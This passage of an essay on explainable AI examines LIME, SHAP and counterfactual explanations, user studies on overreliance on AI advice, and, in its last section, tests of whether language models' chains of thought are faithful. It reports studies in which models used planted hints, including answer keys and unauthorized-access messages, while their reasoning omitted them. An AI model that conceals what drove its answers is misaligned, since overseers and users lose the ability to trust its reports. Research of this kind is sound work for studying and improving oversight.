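| What if my blood pressure were normal? | 0.3, no alarm | 0.45, no alarm | 0.6, alarm |
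| What would high lactate add if my blood pressure were normal? | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The additive formula reproduces the patient's own score exactly but gives a badly wrong answer to the third question. The LIME surrogate gets the score wrong but is right about every alarm. Neither helps with the last question, because both replace a joint effect with two separate ones.

### Reasons or rationalizations

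Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that methods like LIME and SHAP produce rationalizations and present them as reasons. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design". This charge is more serious than saying that someone has misread a correct bar chart, a mistake that better training might prevent.

Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits students based on their college grades and law school admission test scores. They invented data for 150 applicants, trained a small neural network to separate those who should be admitted from those who should not, and drew a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary. Near the average applicant, the line and the curve almost coincide. But an applicant with a test score of 175 would infer from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires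 at least 3.4. The school could draw another line that fits better near that applicant, but then two applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had given them incompatible rules.

Babic and Cohen compare the methods to a court clerk explaining a judge's decision to a prisoner who was denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone granted parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk's method would have supported the shirt as an explanation equally well. The prisoner may spend a year studying for a diploma that makes no difference, and a group that wants to challenge the judge may attack the wrong policy.

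This analogy understates what some methods can do. The clerk can't ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added to the file, but LIME does something very similar when it runs the model on altered copies of a record. If the model doesn't use an input, changing that input never changes the output, so LIME will give it a coefficient close to zero.

The analogy suits the version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs using their links to the known ones. Suppose the toy model ignored the X-ray machine, so that risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × B. Compared with the same past patients as before, our patient gets 0.25 for lactate, 0.10 for blood pressure and 0.10 for the machine. Like the blue T-shirt in the analogy, the machine gets credit although the model never uses it. Its credit equals that of blood pressure because the two always went together in those past patients.

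Explanations can also differ from person to person without being insincere. In the toy model, high lactate matters a great deal if a patient has low blood pressure and not at all otherwise. A doctor could therefore stress high lactate to one patient and dismiss it to another, and both explanations would be right. A local result misleads when someone presents it as a general rule, as the law school did by giving applicants a formula.

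The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, defends rationalizations. She holds that people who ask about a decision mostly want a justification, and that any legitimate reason consistent with the facts will do. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that their income was too low, if it was, even without knowing whether income affected the score. Philosophers would call this a normative reason, one that could justify the decision, rather than a motivating reason, one that led to it.

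Babic and Cohen reply that people need to know each other's motivating reasons to plan. They imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but gives a different good reason, the follower won't know to slow down at the next cloud, and they may collide. Legitimate reasons can also conceal a pattern of discrimination. A racist judge's rulings might each look defensible when read alone, even if the judge cites a lack of remorse whenever a Black defendant gets a long sentence and never holds it against white defendants.

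On the ward, Hadfield's standard is good enough if the patient asks, "Is there a good reason to move me?", because the doctor can examine the patient and answer without mentioning the model. The standard fails if the patient wants to test the score. Suppose the laboratory reports that it mixed up two lactate samples. The patient needs to know whether the score depended on the lactate reading, and a justification that merely could have supported the score doesn't show whether it did.

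Human judges often don't know what moved them, so Babic and Cohen accept that courts have to review the reasons judges state. They would be stricter with models, because developers can often build an interpretable one whose reasons anyone can see. They count whatever causally connects a model's inputs to its output as a motivating reason. By that standard, a correct counterfactual explanation gives a reason, because making the stated change would change the output. They direct their criticism at LIME and similar methods. They are open to letting people run a model themselves, but expect only limited benefits.

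### Explanations as idealizations

Scientists get a good deal of understanding from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call this kind of distortion an idealization. If it is acceptable in physics, it may also be acceptable in explanations of machine-learning models.

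In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) thinks that nobody can give a true causal explanation of an opaque model's decision, but that representations that aren't strictly true can help people understand things. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is false. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and calls such representations "true enough" for some purposes.

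If an explanation only had to be simple and useful, many bad ones would qualify too. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to separate acceptable distortions from deceptive ones by comparing the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. The developers later dropped this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The gas law is also false in one respect, since it leaves out particle interactions, but these make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. The Dutch model's false assumption distorted what people were using the model to find out, which was who was responsible for the pollution.

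Sullivan adopts an account on which a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Fleisher argued in 2022 that feature attributions meet this standard because they simplify, pick out the inputs that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern in the model. Sullivan finds that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail to meet it.

The LIME surrogate for the toy model leaves out the interaction between lactate and blood pressure, much as the gas law leaves out the interactions between particles. The surrogate fails because that interaction contributes 0.6 of our patient's 0.9. If it had contributed only 0.01, a straight-line formula would have been an excellent idealization.

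Whether a simplification makes a difference also depends on the question. It is harmless when correcting it would not change the answer. For example, a screen that shows only the top two reasons omits the portable machine. This does no harm to a patient who asks why the alarm went off, because the risk without the machine would still have been 0.7, but it misleads a patient who asks whether the score reflects anything besides their own condition.

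Questioners also need to know which questions a simplified explanation can answer reliably. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that simplified explanations keep their value as long as people know where and how they depart from the model. Páez requires full disclosure of a surrogate's limits. A hospital screen with three colored bars doesn't display those limits, and few doctors could list them from memory.

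Páez doubts that trial and error can make up for this. He thinks people who change inputs and watch the output learn only weak generalizations, because real "what if" reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. This is too pessimistic for a question about one patient, since rerunning the model with normal blood pressure shows exactly what score it would have given that patient. But the doctor can't conclude that blood pressure matters as much for another patient, whose lactate may be normal.

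An accurate explanation can also omit so much that it is nearly worthless. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly the same. Both show which part of the image the network used but not how it used it, so neither explains why the network assigned one label over the other. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. A doctor given a saliency map for "pneumonia" could ask for the "no pneumonia" map and check whether it differs.

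*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* concedes that such explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity, but argues that they can improve doctors' functional understanding of a model (roughly, what it does rather than how) and help them justify decisions. Finding out whether the explanations actually help requires experiments on users.

### Who chooses the explanation

The company that supplies the hospital's explanations has an interest in what they show, whereas a scientist who idealizes a gas usually has no reason to favor one result over another. The company can also choose among many methods and settings. If it preferred not to discuss the portable machine, it could avoid doing so without saying anything false about the model. It could compare the patient with an average patient on a ward where nine in ten had portable X-rays, which shrinks the machine's bar from 0.20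 to 0.02. It could display only the two largest bars. Or it could offer a counterfactual explanation, which at the present threshold would mention lactate or blood pressure but not the machine.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, call such explanations cherry-picked. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been above $3,000, she had spent ten more years in the same job and she had asked for $100,000 less. The bank does not disclose another counterfactual it knows, that it would have approved the loan if she had been a man. Its explanation is true but omits the fact she would most want to challenge.

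A supplier can mislead people in this way without meaning to. Martens and colleagues note that two runs of an approximate SHAP calculation can produce different lists of important inputs, even with the same model and data. An employee may then keep the list that looks more sensible. Over many such choices, the explanations that reach patients will tend to be plausible, and surprising inputs, such as the type of X-ray machine, will tend to disappear from them.

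*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), reports that developers can also build models whose explanations hide what the models use. It concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same standards. A list of respectable reasons is therefore weak evidence that the model uses no others. An embarrassing reason on the supplier's own display is more informative, because the supplier had a strong motive to leave it out. Someone should still check it against the model, since the explanation method may have made a mistake.

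Goldman's novice looks for an expert's interests and biases, and here the patient has to do the same for whoever set up the explanation. It helps if the hospital settles the method, the comparison group and the number of reasons to display before anyone sees a patient's score, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a case. Patients and doctors can also choose the question. If the doctor asks for a rerun with a fixed scanner, the company can't pick a comparison that suits it better. But someone first has to suspect the scanner, and a selective explanation makes that less likely.

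### Why the score is high, and why the patient is ill

Even if the model is reliable, the explanation is completely faithful, and nobody chose it to please, the explanation describes only the model. Martens and colleagues point out that asking why a system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy, and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. In the hospital, a patient who asks "Why is my risk high?" could be asking about the score or about their own body.

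Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in reliability or faithfulness will turn an answer to one question into an answer to the other. They describe a chain of approximations,

f ← h\* ← g\*

in which f is the real phenomenon, h\* is the trained model and g\* is the explanation. Reliability is a matter of whether the model's predictions match what happens, so it concerns the link between h\* and f. Faithfulness concerns the link between g\* and h\*. Researchers often want to know something else, which is whether the phenomenon itself works the way the model does. Testing reliability requires only the phenomenon's outcomes, and testing faithfulness requires only the model. Neither test uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so perfect marks on both would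 leave the question open.

Low blood pressure and portable X-rays always occurred together in the hospital's records, so the original formula and the version that swaps B and C, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × C + 0.2 × B, are equally reliable on those records. We can give a faithful explanation of each by reading the formula. High lactate is dangerous in combination with low blood pressure according to one, and in combination with a portable X-ray machine according to the other. They can't both describe what happens in a patient's body, and no further test on these records would tell them apart.

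A doctor can tell at once which is more credible, but only by using knowledge from outside the chain. Lactate builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, and low blood pressure can reduce their oxygen supply, but an X-ray machine does not. Oh and Jin write that such knowledge can come from independent theory, evidence from systems whose workings people already know, earlier support for a proposed mechanism, and experiments on the phenomenon itself.

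They reject a strong use of explanations in science, which assumes that a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. They accept a weaker use, in which the explanation suggests how the phenomenon might work and gives researchers something to investigate. But they add that even a suggestion needs outside support before it deserves to be taken seriously, because a model may rely on accidents of its training data. Duede's mathematicians used their network in this weaker way when it led them to a conjecture about knots.

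The argument does not apply to ordinary prediction. Oh and Jin agree that someone can reasonably believe a reliable model's output without an explanation of why it is right. If the patient only has to decide whether to move to the other unit, the model's good record on similar patients may be enough, whichever formula produced the score.

Treatment is different because it is meant to change the outcome. Changing the scanner entry to "fixed" lowers our patient's score from 0.9 to 0.7, but nobody would expect a second X-ray on a fixed scanner to make the patient safer. The same inference seems much more plausible for lactate. A faithful explanation shows that the score would fall to 0.3 if the lactate reading were normal, and the doctor might take this as grounds for a treatment that lowers lactate. But if lactate is only a sign of the danger and not a cause, the treatment would lower the score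 and leave the patient just as ill. To find out whether the treatment helps, the doctor needs evidence from patients who received it, such as a clinical trial.

The difference between the two formulas also matters if hospital routines change, as with the overnight blood test. Suppose the radiology department starts sending patients with low blood pressure to a fixed scanner. For a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, the original formula then gives 0.7 and sets off the alarm, while the swapped one gives 0.3 and does not. A doctor who had seen a faithful explanation of the swapped formula could have objected before the change.

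## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

To study whether doctors actually object when an explanation gives them reason to, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong.

### What to measure

An explanation helps someone question advice if it leads them to reject more of the wrong advice while still following the right advice. Researchers therefore have to report how often people follow right advice (F) and how often they reject wrong advice (R), both with and without the explanation.

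Average accuracy mixes the two. For yes-or-no decisions, if the model is right in a share a of cases, then

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, the doctor follows 60 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With explanations, the doctor follows 72 of the right ones but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the doctor now follows 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Following every recommendation would result in 80 correct decisions.

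Trust ratings are even less informative. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude that does not rise and fall with it. People may also follow advice just to save time. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless lesions) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

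The two rates describe many decisions, and a single decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the system, even in the rare case where it is wrong. Similarly, a patient who accepted a well-tested score was not careless just because the forecast failed.

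### Judging the price of used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but did not do so professionally. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers. A language model made three assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications (such as mileage and year), and one from both. The combined assessment served as the advice and was right for 75% of the listings.

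The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60. The first group saw only the overall advice, and the second also saw separate assessments of the photograph and the specifications. The third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and the fourth saw the overall advice and both assessments, with a written explanation for each of the three.

With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy rose by about three points, but only because they agreed with the system more often. The best group decided correctly 66.9% of the time, which was less often than the advice was right, so every group would have done better by accepting all of it.

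Showing the separate assessments had a clearer drawback. People followed more of the right advice (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%). If the system had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, showing the assessments would have slightly lowered their accuracy.

The effect appeared only when the photograph and specification assessments agreed. For those cars, showing people the assessments reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same language model, so their agreement was much like agreement from Goldman's second expert, who has no independent way to judge the first. When the assessments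 disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, although a careful reader might have taken the conflict as a warning.

Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a moderate fall or a small rise in how often people rejected it when they were given explanations. Participants also never learned which of their decisions were correct, whereas a doctor who uses a model for months may learn to recognize some of its mistakes.

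### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Each explanation was a short text supporting the answer. The researchers did not assume that it described how the model had reached that answer.

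| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People rejected few wrong answers in any condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

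Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. When responses gave an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. People evidently found the explanations convincing whether the answer was right or wrong.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident and only on certain questions, which may also have been easier to get right.

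The effect of the sources is harder to interpret, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Reading the sources probably helped, though people who open links may also be more careful in other ways. The links were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer more convincing.

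Written reasons had a similar effect in a different task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Written reasoning from the AI made them accept more of its wrong judgments and reject fewer of its right ones, whereas highlighting words in the tutor's response did neither. Average accuracy did not change significantly, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in behavior.

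### Explanations compared with evidence

If people rarely open links, it may help to put the evidence in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false and the system's certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on in the same window. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

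One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third also read an explanation of what made the system uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance, because every group had it. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than declaring a verdict wrong, so these figures are hard to compare with those from the other studies.

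The study did find that explanations changed what people read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were weak. A doctor who sees a list of reasons for a risk score might likewise spend less time on the patient's chart.

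### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states, and each saw nine cases. The experiment randomly assigned 226 participants to receive the AI predictions with explanations and the other 231 to receive the predictions alone.

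The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat in the image. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, 11.3 points lower than without AI. With explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below that baseline.

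The explanations therefore recovered only about two of the 11 points, even though they showed the fault. Many clinicians apparently did not see highlighted fat as a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map doesn't show how the model used the highlighted area, so a clinician could have taken that area to be merely the part of the body the model had examined.

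### The verification hypothesis

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people check whether the advice is correct. In one of their examples, an AI system says that a maze has a way out, which the user can test only by solving the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This can confirm that there is a way out, but an invalid route doesn't prove that there is none.

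The same type of explanation, such as highlighted text, may let people verify an answer in one task but not in another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights several enthusiastic remarks, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover the mistake, the user has to read the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

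On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters little for a single decision. A person can check a route through the maze just as easily if the system reached its answer some other way and drew the route afterwards. The patient could not use even a perfectly faithful list of a model's weights to check whether the forecast was right.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from published experiments to see whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. This is a stricter test than whether people caught more mistakes. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the system's advice. The combination beat both in only three of these, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the advice and the system's confidence in it. In the other five cases, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination beat both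 every time. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced their decisions.

The newer experiments mostly fit the hypothesis. The used-car explanations gave reasons for a price judgment but no independent evidence about the car, and people did not reject more of the wrong advice. People could check Theta's sources, and they could notice its contradictions with simple arithmetic. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

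They also note that most studies record whether people followed the advice, but few record whether they doubted or checked it. Even in the experiment with Theta, participants who had sources but didn't open them did somewhat better when its answer was wrong than participants who had no sources. Checking the sources cannot explain that difference, but differences between the two groups of people might.

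The biased models are a harder case. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can occasionally expose an obvious flaw, as when a system for detecting lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Highlighting body fat exposed a flaw of this kind, yet it helped clinicians very little. Such an explanation shows that the model's reason is bad, but the diagnosis may still be right, since an overweight patient may also have heart failure. The clinician still has to make the diagnosis independently.

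### Studies in which explanations helped

Some medical studies report benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The averages don't show whether the improvement came from rejecting wrong predictions or accepting right ones.

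*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* gives more direct evidence, from laypeople reading radiology reports. In some tasks, both the participants' first judgments and the AI's predictions were wrong. After seeing the explanations for those predictions, they moved toward the right answer.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined when explanations help. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge AI advice on 80 chest X-rays each. The advice was right 70% of the time and came with a written explanation, a saliency map, both or neither. Three radiologists had separately graded how much of each explanation was medically correct.

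Over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people who had only a written explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than those who also had a saliency map. Participants still tended to prefer written explanations, and they thought the system with saliency maps was less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

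Seeing both the text and the map raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning that right advice came with a mostly correct explanation or wrong advice with a mostly incorrect one. For example, the text might describe a finding and the map show its supposed location, so a doctor could look there and find nothing. When the quality did not match, explanations tended to make people less accurate, and doctors on a ward have no panel of radiologists to tell them which kind of explanation they are seeing.

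In these cases, people could compare the explanation with something in front of them, such as a skin lesion, a report or an X-ray, and knew enough to use the comparison. Both conditions seem to matter, but they may not be enough. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. They had the scans and the expertise, but a highlighted region is not a finding that they could confirm or reject.

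The patient's risk score is harder to verify than any of these diagnoses because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Nobody can tell from the bars for lactate and blood pressure whether the patient will deteriorate. The doctor can still check whether the readings are correct, and the explanation indicates which to check first. This would be easier if the screen showed the laboratory result and its time next to each bar. The hospital could also ask doctors to record their own estimate before they see the score. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it, though making them think first takes more time and effort.

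## When a language model explains itself

The hospital's risk model returns only a number. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can also answer questions in ordinary sentences. Suppose the doctor pastes the patient's chart into one and asks whether to move the patient. The model recommends the move and, when asked why, gives a clear paragraph about high lactate and low blood pressure. The patient can question any sentence and get another clear paragraph, so it again seems possible to answer Walton's request for backup evidence. But the explanation could be just as clear and still be unfaithful, meaning inaccurate about what the model did.

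### Reasoning before the answer and reasons given afterwards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text so far. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, so it can affect the answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm may write that the third side is 13 cm and then use that written result to get 30 cm.

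When a language model justifies an answer it has already given, it computes the justification from the question, the answer and whatever else is in the conversation. The justification may be true, but it cannot have affected the answer.

It isn't always obvious which kind of text a user is reading. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually put them in a separate block and then write an answer that gives its own reasons. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 test of thirty models, notes that the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show users only a summary of the reasoning. A doctor who wants to quote "the model's reasoning" should first find out whether it is the original text, a summary or part of the answer.

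The doctor could also ask the language model to explain the hospital's risk score, which comes from a different program. The explanation would only be a guess based on the chart, unless the language model could rerun that program or had the results of an explanation method.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test a chain of thought by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
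2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this experiment from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen option.

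Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from the user or an expert
- an earlier reply in which the model had supposedly chosen the option
- a visual mark beside the option
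- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the code of a program that would grade the answer
- a message offering the answer through unauthorized access

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

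Real patients' charts contain similar hints. The doctor may have typed "I suspect sepsis" before asking for advice, or the notes may include a colleague's opinion. If the model follows either opinion but cites only the laboratory results, its agreement looks like an independent second opinion. It may add no more than the agreement of Goldman's second expert, who repeats whatever the first one believes.

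*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it also varied with the type of hint. Among hints that had changed their answers, the models acknowledged 79.4% of those about unauthorized access but only 53.9% of the expert opinions, which are the hints most like a doctor's hunch.

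The exact percentages depend on how the test is run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or because the model version and the criteria for acknowledgment differed. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* couldn't reproduce the 39% with its main judge, a recent language model used to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Using an older judge on the same texts gave a result close to the original figure.

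An advisee who reads only a model's final answer may not learn that a hint was present. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

All thirty models in the 2026 test also acknowledged hints less often when the hints were right than when they were wrong. Part of the gap could arise because a model given a right hint may also find a valid argument for the answer, but the gap remained when the judge counted any mention of the hint. A model that agrees with a correct doctor may therefore look more independent than it is. More reassuringly, newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones.

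Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought has to compress a huge computation into a short text, and leaving something out does not make the rest false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing more computation per answer raised the share of hints mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings.

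They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning text without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that this happens because hidden information can influence each choice of what to write next while every step still sounds plausible. For example, the doctor's remark about sepsis might lead the model to write more about lactate, which would then really contribute to the recommendation.

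This is a good reason not to call every such text a fabrication. It helps the patient less, because the omitted remark may be what the patient would dispute. But hint tests create pressure on purpose, so their rates don't show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, though in a relatively low percentage of responses.

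### Inserting an error into the reasoning

A second test checks whether the answer depends on the written steps. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small language model.

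| Task | Accuracy without the error | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

How many responses were classed as ignoring an error rather than correcting it depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted them, but the figures in the last column did not. The kind of error doesn't explain the pattern either. Only the school mathematics problems had received numerical errors, so Jia and Mu also put them into harder arithmetic problems, where 64.5% led to a wrong answer.

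On the easy problems, the answer seldom depended on the altered step, so a patient who found a mistake in the written reasoning would learn little about whether the answer was wrong. On hard problems, such a mistake is a much better reason to doubt the answer.

The test measures only how the text influences the answer. A model that follows an inserted error has used that step, but something it never wrote down may also have influenced its answer. The results also come from small models. One that was specially trained for reasoning followed errors less often across all the tasks.

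### Changing the factor the model called decisive

An explanation in words often implies a prediction. If the model writes that high lactate decided its recommendation, the recommendation should change when the lactate is normal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They consider a model's description of itself consistent if it matches the model's behavior across a set of related inputs, and they propose training models to meet that standard.

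The doctor can run a simple version without access to the model's weights:

1. Ask the model which factor decided its recommendation.
2. Open a new conversation and paste in the same chart with only that factor changed.
3. Repeat both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.
4. Do the same with a factor the model did not mention.

The new conversation is necessary because the old one contains the model's explanation, which could influence its next answer.

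Suppose the model recommends the move in 18 of 20 runs with the real chart and in 17 of 20 with a normal lactate. Then lactate was not decisive, even if the explanation gave it as the reason. If deleting "I suspect sepsis" reduces the number to 6, the doctor's remark mattered far more than lactate. In that case the recommendation mostly repeated the doctor's suspicion, and the patient should give it little weight as a second opinion.

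A vague explanation, such as "The overall picture is concerning", can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict what would happen if any particular reading changed. The doctor can ask a more precise question, such as "Would you still recommend the move if the lactate were normal?", and then check the reply. Even if the reply is correct, the recommendation may also depend on factors that nobody thought to change.

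### Comparing an explanation with the computation inside

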